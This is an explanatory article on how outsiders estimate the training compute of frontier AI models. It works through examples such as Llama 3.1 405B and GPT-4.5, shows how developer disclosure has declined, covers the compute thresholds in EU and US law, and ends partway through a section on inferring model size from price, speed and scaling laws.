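# Why the training compute of frontier AI models has become harder to estimate from outside

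## What is training compute, and how do outsiders calculate it?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Large models need so many that people write the totals as powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP means 10 to the power 26 operations. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a chip works.

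A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token of English averages just under four characters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and in doing so learns a great deal about language and the world. Post-training covers all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and it can include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and is adjusted to score higher.

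Training compute usually means the compute used for pretraining and post-training in the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes experiments and runs that developers abandon partway. One practical reason is that developers seldom report how much compute they used on earlier versions, as the research institute Epoch AI points out in its methods guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

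Governments want the figure because some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, use it to identify models subject to extra duties. Researchers want it because, as Epoch AI argued in *Please Report Your Compute*, it helps them forecast new capabilities and distinguish progress due to scale from progress due to better algorithms.

Outsiders have two standard ways of calculating training compute. The first uses the model's design and the amount of training data, and the second uses the chips and how long they ran. Both follow a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI, which Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* also followed.

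### Counting the operations

The first method fits on one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and is the sum of a 2 and a 4. The 2 comes from the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction. For every token, the model multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter.

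Training then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and works backwards through the model's layers to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because each layer needs two calculations that are each roughly as large as its forward one. The first finds how the layer's parameters affect the error, and the second finds how its inputs affect the error. The preceding layer uses the second result in its own calculations. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six. Updating the parameters adds little arithmetic, because developers do it once per batch of text, and batches for the largest Llama 3 model grew to 16 million tokens.

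"Training tokens" here means tokens processed. If a developer runs the same text through the model three times, it counts three times.

A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides many of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the parameter count in the formula should include only the active ones. If a hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of 20.

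The formula is an approximation even for dense models. It mainly omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the same text. This part grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because it stays relatively small as long as the model's internal width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) is more than a twelfth of the text length, and their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. The formula also leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, and this matters mostly for small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) still derives the 6 in the same way but cautions that this omission can bias estimates for those models.

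Estimates can also be wrong because some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI counts them as two, as chipmakers usually do when they state the speed of their chips.

### Counting the chips

The second method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

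Peak speed is the rate on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips have to wait for data from memory. In a large run they also wait for each other, since thousands of them have to exchange results over a network. Epoch AI's database documentation lists typical utilisation for large runs as around 30–50%. Some runs fall outside that range. In its methods guide, Epoch AI cites reports of 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model.

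The estimate also depends on the number format, because chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. NVIDIA lists a peak for its H100 chip of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. An outsider who guesses the wrong format is off by a factor of two, on top of any error in estimating utilisation.

The method is attractive because it needs little information. In a blog post on Image GPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI wrote that training the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one NVIDIA V100 chip over 2,500 days. The post did not mention the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%. Multiplying these figures gives 8.1e21 FLOP. Because the peak rate and the utilisation both depend on guesses, Epoch AI prefers to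 count operations whenever a developer has published enough to do so.

In its guidelines on how developers should estimate their own training compute, the European Commission (2025) set out the same two methods that researchers use, calling them "architecture-based" and "hardware-based".

### Llama 3.1 405B by both routes

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published nearly everything an outsider could ask for. The company released the model in July 2024. It is dense, a choice Meta made to keep training stable, so there is no difference between total and active parameters. It has 405 billion of them, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The first method gives:

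6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta's paper gives the same figure for pretraining, 3.8e25. The match suggests the arithmetic is right, but it adds little evidence that the estimate is accurate, since Meta very likely used the same formula.

NVIDIA has published a layer-by-layer count for this model that includes attention. It gives about 2.65e12 operations per token, 9% more than the short formula's 2.43e12. Nearly all of the difference comes from the attention operations that the short formula leaves out. The embedding parameters, which are a concern with small models, account for about half a percent of NVIDIA's total.

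Towards the end of pretraining, Meta also trained the model on much longer texts so it could handle up to 128,000 tokens at once. This stage used about 800 billion tokens, apparently on top of the 15.6 trillion. Attention takes a lot of compute at that length, and Meta raised the length in six steps, so the exact compute is hard to calculate. But even if all the texts had been full length, the stage would have added only about 12% by NVIDIA's way of counting. So for a frontier model of 2024, the one-line formula comes within perhaps 20% of a careful count of pretraining compute.

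For the second method the key number is on the model card, the fact sheet that Meta publishes alongside the model files. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* card covers all three sizes of the family and lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest. (On 16,384 chips, the most Meta used at once, that would be about 78 days without a break.) Converted to seconds and multiplied by the BF16 peak, those hours could have delivered 1.1e26 FLOP if the chips had never fallen short of their top speed. At 35% utilisation:

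30.84e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

The match somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because 35% is the utilization one would pick already knowing the answer. An outsider who had only the chip-hours would have used the ordinary range of 30–50% and estimated between 3.3e25 and 5.5e25 operations. The operation count falls near the bottom of that range.

Meta's own measurements of utilisation were somewhat higher, from 38% to 43% depending on the setup. A few things could explain why the whole job works out at 35%. The measurements describe chips that are busy training, but Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, although it kept effective training time above 90%. The long-text stage also used chip-hours, and its tokens are apparently not among the 15.6 trillion. The total may also include some post-training, since the model card describes it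 only as the time required for training each model. Meta gives a single figure for chip-hours, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed.

If an outsider uses a developer's measured utilisation in the hardware formula, the two estimates are no longer independent. Engineers calculate utilisation by counting the model's operations and dividing by the number the chips could have performed at peak, so the hardware estimate then relies partly on the first method. The generic 30–50% range is cruder but provides a more independent check.

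The check can still reveal an error of a factor of two in either direction, though not one of 20%. If Meta had trained on twice as many tokens as it said, the published chip-hours would imply a utilisation of about 69%. NVIDIA's own benchmark for this model, which the company tuned on up to 2,304 H100s, reached only about 54% in the same number format. If Meta had trained on half as many tokens as it said, utilisation would be 17%, which would be strangely low for a team that had put so much effort into efficiency.

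The older estimates were trustworthy because outsiders could check them using two methods that rely on different facts. A misreported parameter count or a wrong guess about utilisation would throw off only one of the two results. Epoch AI tried both methods on a handful of models for which it had the necessary details and found that the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. It advises using both where possible. Because the facts usually come from the same developer, comparing the results can't rule out consistent misreporting, but it does catch honest slips and misreadings, which are probably more common.

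### Epoch AI's database and its confidence grades

Much of what the public knows about training compute comes from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that tracks and forecasts the development of AI. Its free database covers more than 3,500 machine learning models going back to 1950. If a developer has published a compute figure, the institute records it. Otherwise its staff estimate the figure, usually by one of the two methods above, and attach notes explaining their reasoning.

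The database's main compute figure includes pretraining and the training of any earlier model the developer built on, while a separate column records fine-tuning compute. This separation made little difference to comparisons when post-training was a small addition to pretraining. It matters more for models with long reinforcement-learning phases, for which the "6 × parameters × tokens" formula is also not sufficient.

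Each record has a grade that indicates how far off the estimate might be, expressed as an error factor. A factor of 3 means that the true value may be as low as a third of the estimate or as high as three times it. The table applies the grades to an estimate of 4e25 FLOP, close to the figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Grade | Error factor | Range around an estimate of 4e25 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
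| Confident | 3 | 1.3e25 to 1.2e26 | The developer's own figures, or an estimate that needs only a mild assumption, such as utilisation |
| Likely | 10 | 4e24 to 4e26 | An estimate with a larger ambiguity in one of its inputs |
| Speculative | about 30 | 1.3e24 to 1.2e27 | Plausible ranges for unpublished hardware and training time, leaks, or benchmark scores |

From end to end, a "Confident" range spans a factor of 9 and a "Speculative" one a factor of roughly 1,000. A "Confident" estimate of 4e25 FLOP puts a model above the AI Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, but a "Likely" estimate of the same size doesn't settle the question, because its wider range includes values below the threshold.

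Since June 2024 the institute has defined the grades as 90% confidence intervals. If the grades are well judged, the true value should fall within the stated range for about nine records in ten. The public page simply calls "Confident" records accurate within a factor of 3, which could give the wrong impression that the range is a hard limit. Staff set the ranges by looking at which inputs they had to assume and judging how wrong each assumption could be, rather than by repeated measurement. Their judgment can be checked only against later disclosures.

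In the documentation's examples, a record stays "Confident" when the estimator has to assume a utilisation between 30% and 50%, because the resulting error is small. MedBERT, which was trained for one week on a single V100, is graded "Likely" because its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits, and together those details could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. The grade also reflects whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain. A model with a well-documented compute figure and an undisclosed dataset size can therefore have a lower grade than its compute figure deserves.

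Llama 3.1 405B easily meets the standard for "Confident" because all three values are published. The documentation's example of the "Speculative" grade is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The institute had no parameter count or token count from OpenAI, and it pieced together the hardware and the length of the run from secondhand reporting.

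## What have developers stopped publishing since GPT-4, and what must they still report?

OpenAI had been far more open about GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that the model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With those two numbers, the short formula gives 3.15e23 FLOP, compared with OpenAI's own total of 3.14e23 in an appendix to the paper.

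Besides those two numbers, the paper includes a table of the layers, width, batch size and learning rate for eight model sizes. Another table divides the training data into five sources and shows how often the model trained on each one. It trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times, for example, but on less than half of the filtered web pages. An outsider who knew only that the five sources held about 499 billion tokens, and assumed that the model had trained on all of them once, would have overestimated the compute by about two thirds.

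OpenAI disclosed less about hardware. The paper names the chip, NVIDIA's V100, and says that Microsoft supplied the cluster, but it does not give the number of chips or the length of the run. So even in 2020, readers could count the operations but could not check the total against the hardware details.

Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out every input that both methods need, as well as the training compute itself. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, which OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned using human feedback. OpenAI wrote that it would give no further details about "architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar".

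OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It also said it planned to share more technical details with third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

The GPT-4 Technical Report plots models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, against their training compute, but doesn't give the compute in FLOP. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss by training models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, fitting a curve relating loss to compute, and extending it to GPT-4's scale. The prediction was accurate, but OpenAI rescaled the chart's compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at exactly 1 and every other model is a fraction of that. If the report had given the absolute compute of even one of the smaller models, readers could have worked out the figure for GPT-4.

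### The record since, developer by developer

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a yearly academic scorecard, is the broadest comparison of what companies now disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Nine indicators cover the compute used in the final training run, the compute used including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, the compute provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides compute among its teams.

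The table shows the results for nine of the companies. Its last two columns cover the inputs for counting operations.

| Developer and model | Compute indicators met (of 9) | Model size disclosed? | Training data size disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 1 | No | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 1 | No | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
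| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 9 | Yes | Yes |

Google and xAI scored barely higher than the two companies that scored zero. Nine of the 13 companies met at least one compute indicator, and nine named their compute provider, so any company with a single point must have earned it for naming its provider. Google's provider is presumably Google itself. Meta's second point appears to be for reporting carbon emissions, which it put at 1,999 tons for training Llama 4.

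The zeros for OpenAI and Anthropic rest on somewhat different evidence. OpenAI, like Google and Meta, filled in its own transparency report for the index, so it could have claimed credit for any compute figure it had published. Anthropic and xAI did not submit reports, so Wan and colleagues searched their public documents, by hand and with an AI agent, and then sent the companies the provisional scores to correct. The researchers could still have missed something, though a published compute figure for a leading model would be hard to overlook.

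The table also shows that outsiders can sometimes make a good estimate even when a developer has a low compute score. Alibaba met only one compute indicator, the same number as Google, but it disclosed the size of Qwen 3 and of its training data, which anyone can put into the formula. DeepSeek got no credit for stating its total compute, but it disclosed the hardware, the length of the run, and the model and data sizes, so outsiders can use both methods. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed neither their total compute nor the main inputs needed to estimate it.

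These companies have all released newer models since May 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's database as of February 2026, also found no published parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Missing figures can distort trends and make countries harder to compare. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates real growth because the leading laboratories no longer report theirs. US models appear to use more training compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI can't fully substantiate this for recent years because US developers have not reported their compute directly.

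The transparency index offers some evidence that disclosure has declined since 2024. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. In the last year, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged. Cases in which a company published a figure and later stopped are better evidence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6e23 FLOP for the 2024 index but gave no figure in 2025. The number of companies submitting reports also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025.

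### Open weights help, but their documentation is slipping too

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and, if it is a mixture-of-experts model, work out how many are active for each token. Outsiders then depend on the developer for only one of the two inputs to a compute estimate, the number of training tokens.

Most open-weight models are still released with information about the size of their training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 of the transparency index's indicators, applied only to pretraining. Of these releases, 27 were open-weight, and the other 14 also came with training code and substantial information about the data. The requirement on data size was met by 23 of the 27, and for those an outsider can usually make a decent estimate of pretraining compute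 in a few minutes.

Islam and Zaman also found that only two of the 41 releases met their requirement on compute used in the final training run, and only two met the one on the length of the run. But their criteria are strict, and they gave no credit to developers that had published chip-hours or compute budgets without explaining their method or making clear which training stage the numbers covered. Their list of what Meta's documentation gained between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 also omits compute usage, even though Meta's paper gives a pretraining total for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Their count is therefore a poor guide to how many of these models outsiders can make compute estimates for.

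Islam and Zaman's scoring is more useful for showing change over time. They compared 24 pairs of successive releases within the same family. The total score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On the compute indicators, there were six gains and ten losses. DeepSeek's total score held at 6 out of 24 for its first three releases in the sample, then fell to 5, 4 and finally 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even the OLMo family, whose developer publishes its code and data, lost credit for final-run compute between its second and third versions, although it gained credit for hardware.

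A developer could lose points in this study by leaving a procedure unchanged and not saying so, because the researchers gave credit for older documentation only if the developer had explicitly stated that it still applied. A loss therefore doesn't mean that a developer withdrew a document or decided to hide something. Small differences between releases may not mean much either, because ChatGPT produced the first round of scores and the two researchers then checked them one after the other, so the second could see the earlier decisions. But whatever the reason, compute is harder to estimate when a developer doesn't say whether an old figure still applies.

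### How many models have no estimate at all?

The studies above measure what developers publish. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asked how often anyone, whether a developer or an outsider, had produced a usable compute figure. He assembled records of 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026, taking compute values from Epoch AI, Our World in Data, and developers' release reports. He found no estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate.

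Costa calls this an audit sample, not a census. He chose systems partly because they had the records he needed for a planned analysis of compute and capability, and this seems to have affected the result. His capability measure came from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. METR results existed for 26 of the closed systems and none of the open-weight ones. Compute figures existed for 43 systems, and seven systems had both, so all 62 systems in the sample (26 + 43 − 7) had at least one of the two measurements.

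An open-weight system without a compute estimate would therefore have had neither, and no such system appears in the sample. Every open-weight model in the sample had an estimate, but this may reflect how Costa built the sample more than how well outsiders cover such models. The figure for closed models is more reliable. Of the 26 closed systems that METR had tested, 19 (73%) lacked a compute estimate, and METR's choice of systems has no obvious connection to whether anyone had estimated their compute. But this group is small, and METR probably concentrates on the most capable models, so the share among all closed models could be quite different.

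A missing estimate also doesn't prove that a model's training compute can't be estimated. Epoch AI may not have got to the model yet, or may have decided that the available clues were too weak to justify a number. Either could explain why there are no estimates for closed models released in 2026.

The gap still makes research harder, because studying how capability grows with compute requires both measurements for the same model. Costa had both for seven of 62 closed systems, and he warns against treating the missing values as random. Whether a figure exists depends on who made the model, how they released it and when. A trend fitted only to models with figures would therefore describe an older and more open part of the industry.

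### Do the reasons for secrecy apply to compute?

In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. Wan and colleagues add legal exposure, since several developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data. Anthropic settled one of these, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. These concerns are serious, but they apply more strongly to some details than to others, and total training compute is among the less revealing.

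The legal worry is mainly about where the data came from. A list of books or websites could help a plaintiff, while a total token count would help much less, and a total FLOP count less still. Wan and colleagues connect the lawsuits to secrecy about data. They suggest that companies keep compute secret for commercial reasons, since those that invest enormous sums in it may see it as a central advantage over their rivals.

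That explanation is plausible. A rival that knew both a model's test results and its training compute could judge whether the developer was ahead because of better methods or because it had used more compute, and could plan its own spending accordingly. It could also roughly estimate the cost of the run. But a developer could publish the total and still keep secret the model's size, the number of training tokens, the data itself and the training method. By the short formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens needs about 3e25 FLOP, and so does one with 500 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion.

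The safety argument for secrecy also seems weaker for compute totals than for methods, though it has some merit. OpenAI did not explain in its report how disclosure would cause harm. One reasonable concern is that technical details would help less careful developers build powerful models. Details of architecture and training methods could clearly do that. A compute total would help such a developer estimate roughly how much hardware to buy, but not work out how to use it. Publishing the total might also encourage a race by showing competitors how far behind they were.

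Wan and colleagues argue that company choice explains a good deal of the secrecy, because IBM and Writer work in the same industry and disclosed everything on the compute list. Their example shows that full disclosure is feasible, but it is weaker evidence that disclosure would do little harm to OpenAI or Google. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, for whom transparency can be a selling point, and neither is competing to train the largest model. The index team also observes that the models believed to have used the most compute come from the most secretive developers, as one would expect if companies with more to protect disclosed less.

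The GPT-4 report provides some of the best evidence that compute figures are useful. OpenAI used its own figures to predict GPT-4's performance before training had finished. It wrote that accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety, and that it hoped such forecasts would become a common goal in the field. Outside researchers need the same kind of data to make or check these forecasts. Rounded totals would serve many of their purposes, since they are often trying to tell 1e25 FLOP from 1e26. The case for withholding a rounded total looks considerably weaker than the case for withholding model sizes, data and methods, though a company might still prefer to withhold all of them.

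### What the law requires

Legislators want to decide, preferably before release, which models deserve attention. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the best available first filter because a developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can help verify it without learning how the model works. Heim and Koessler also stress that compute is a crude proxy for risk, so crossing a threshold should lead to closer examination but should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must take.

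The EU AI Act follows this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. According to one of the Act's recitals, this total includes compute used to generate synthetic data. As Heim and Koessler explain, the provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

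Regulators can get the compute figure in two ways. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 1e25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include the information that shows this. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which they must give to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation includes the computational resources used for training, for instance in FLOP. The documentation duty also covers models below the threshold, although the Act exempts open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

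The public gets much less. The Act protects trade secrets in what companies submit and doesn't require providers to publish their training compute. It requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's presence on that list would suggest, but not prove, that its training compute had passed 1e25 FLOP, because the Commission can also designate models below that threshold on other grounds. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, but the Commission's template lets them state the amount of data in broad ranges, which are of limited help to someone who needs a token count.

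The first US threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 1e26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Biden administration had also used 1e26 in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. State laws have since adopted the same threshold.

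California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a report covering details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. The report does not have to include training compute, and the law has no routine procedure for developers to send that figure to the state.

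New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same threshold of 1e26 operations. According to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law mainly requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under these rules, the public will learn more about how companies handle risk, but not how much compute went into a model.

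Outsiders can sometimes infer a lower bound on a model's compute from a legal threshold. If a developer states that it is publishing a report because California's law requires one for a new model, that model's compute must exceed 1e26 FLOP. But developers also publish safety reports voluntarily, so a report alone is weak evidence that a model crossed the threshold. Even if it did, its compute could be 1.1e26 or 1e27 FLOP, since the same rules apply to both.

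The two thresholds also cover different groups of models. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8e25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and well below the American one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports estimates that roughly 30 publicly available models exceeded 1e25 FLOP in April 2025 and only two exceeded 1e26. It forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed 1e25 FLOP and 45 to 148 will exceed 1e26. Some of these models would not be subject to the laws because they will never be on sale in Europe or the United States.

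Both the counts and the forecasts rest on Epoch AI's data, so the public has relied largely on outside estimates to know which models cross a legal threshold, even though the companies know the answer and European regulators can ask for it. A company near a threshold has to classify its own model, and outsiders have no published figure to check that decision against. For the closed 2026 models in Costa's sample, outsiders had no estimate either.

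## How is a model's compute estimated when its size and data are secret?

When a developer keeps a model's size and training data secret, outsiders can still estimate its training compute from facts that are harder to hide. These include satellite images of data centres, costs that executives mention in interviews, and the model's price, speed and test results. Each can yield a rough compute figure, given enough assumptions.

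Epoch AI's documentation lists three methods for estimating training compute in its database: hardware and running time, operation counts and, when other details are scarce, benchmark scores. It doesn't list a model's price or speed as evidence of its compute, although Epoch AI has used both in its newsletter to estimate model size. It also doesn't list reported spending as a separate method, but Epoch AI has used it to work out chip-hours for a few models.

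### Cluster size and run length

The hardware formula still works if an outsider can estimate how many chips a developer used and for how long. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a good example because the evidence about its hardware is unusually detailed for a closed model.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It based the chip count on its analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third-party estimate. It based the run length on its belief that training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Depending on the exact dates, a run between those months could last 93 to 152 days, which accounts for most of the estimated range.

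The institute used these figures to estimate what the run cost. Converting them to FLOP also requires a number format and a utilisation, and OpenAI published neither. With the H100's BF16 peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 35%, the figure that fitted Llama 3.1 405B, the two ends are:

40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89e14 × 0.35 ≈ 1.1e26 FLOP

100,000 chips × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89e14 × 0.35 ≈ 4.9e26 FLOP

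The range from 1.1e26 to 4.9e26 overstates the uncertainty about chips and days, because it pairs the two low values and the two high values. These are Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles, so there is a 10% chance that the cluster had fewer than 40,000 chips and a 10% chance that the run was shorter than 90 days. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is only 1%. Compute could also fall below 1.1e26 in other ways, for instance if the cluster was very small and the run was of ordinary length, but the total chance is only about 4%, assuming each quantity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that compute was above 4.9e26 is about the same, so combining two 80% intervals this way gives one of about 92%.

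To keep the interval at 80%, one can combine the spreads as independent errors. The chip counts differ by a factor of 2.5 and the run lengths by a factor of 1.83, and the natural logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.61. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.10, which corresponds to a factor of 3.0. The range then runs from about 1.3e26 to 4.0e26 FLOP, with 2.3e26 in the middle.

The errors may not be independent. If OpenAI had planned a fixed amount of compute, a larger cluster would have finished sooner, and the true range would be narrower still. But the calculation treats utilisation as certain. Letting it vary between 30% and 50% gives a range of roughly 1.4e26 to 4.7e26. Training in an 8-bit format at the same utilisation would double the estimate.

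The length of many models' training runs hasn't leaked, so outsiders have to estimate it from past practice. Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 1.4 times a year in a sample of 38 large language models released since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who started later could overtake them. This gives a rough ceiling on training time. But developers can add new chips partway through a run, and multiplying the final number of chips by the full length of the run would then overestimate the compute.

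### When one site isn't the whole story

Epoch AI tied GPT-4.5 to a single site, but Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a discussion of the project that the company had to train the model across several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

If some of those clusters were outside Goodyear, a count of the chips at Goodyear misses them and the compute estimate is too low. But "cluster" could also mean a group of chips in one building, in which case the site count may already include them all. Training across clusters can also make the estimate too high by lowering utilisation, because connections between clusters are usually slower than those within them and chips may spend longer waiting for data. Missing chips could cause the larger error, since a second site of similar size would roughly double the count.

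A site can also have far more capacity than any one run uses, so satellite images show a developer's capacity much better than its actual use. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. In the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train, the site could complete about 70 such runs, or roughly 1.5e27 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. An outsider who saw the buildings and assumed that one model had filled them for three months would estimate that model's compute at 1.5e27 FLOP, even if the developer had divided the site among several models, experiments and serving customers.

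Site-based estimates will become less useful if developers spread training more widely. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that developers still prefer to concentrate hardware in large clusters, but that new algorithms could let them do frontier-scale training on scattered hardware.

### Working back from the bill

Analysts can also estimate chip-hours from reported spending. At $2 per chip-hour, $40 million pays for 20 million H100-hours. With the same peak speed and utilisation as before, that is about 2.5e25 FLOP.

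Epoch AI used this approach for Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral. It divided the known training cost by what Scaleway charges to rent chips, and estimated 1.1e25 FLOP. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". It estimated 3.4e25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. That is a factor of about 3 in either direction, which seems reasonable given how vague the comments were.

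The estimate also depends on which chip price is used. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compared two ways of calculating the cost of training runs. Public cloud rental prices gave figures about twice as high as a detailed accounting of hardware costs, because developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals. An outsider who divides a developer's own cost figure by a public rental price may therefore miss about half the chip-hours.

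Outsiders also need to know what the money paid for. A quoted "training cost" might cover only the final run or also include experiments. Company-wide totals are even harder to use. For example, much of OpenAI's 2024 spending went to things other than the final runs of released models.

### From price and speed to size, and from size to data

To produce each token, chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. Larger models therefore tend to be slower and more expensive to run. A developer can speed up a large model by spreading it over more chips, but past a certain point this raises the cost per token.

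*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used this relationship to estimate GPT-4o's size. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charging $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens per second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil modelled how scaled-down versions of GPT-4 would perform on NVIDIA's H200 chips and judged that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI's technical report did not give GPT-4's parameter count, and any error in the assumed figure carries over to the estimate for GPT-4o.

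Price alone is a much weaker clue. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, compared what companies charge for the same open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 70B, prices ranged from $0.20 to $2.90 per million tokens. MIRI then fitted a line to the cheapest offers for models of different sizes. On that line, GPT-4o's price corresponds to a dense model of about 2 trillion parameters, ten times Erdil's estimate. MIRI treats this as a maximum, because developers of closed models can charge well above cost. It thinks OpenAI sold the original GPT-4 for between one and ten times what it cost to serve.

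Even a good estimate of a model's size leaves the number of training tokens unknown. Analysts usually estimate that number with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's performance to its size and data. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Under this law, training a model to a given level of performance takes the least compute at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter.

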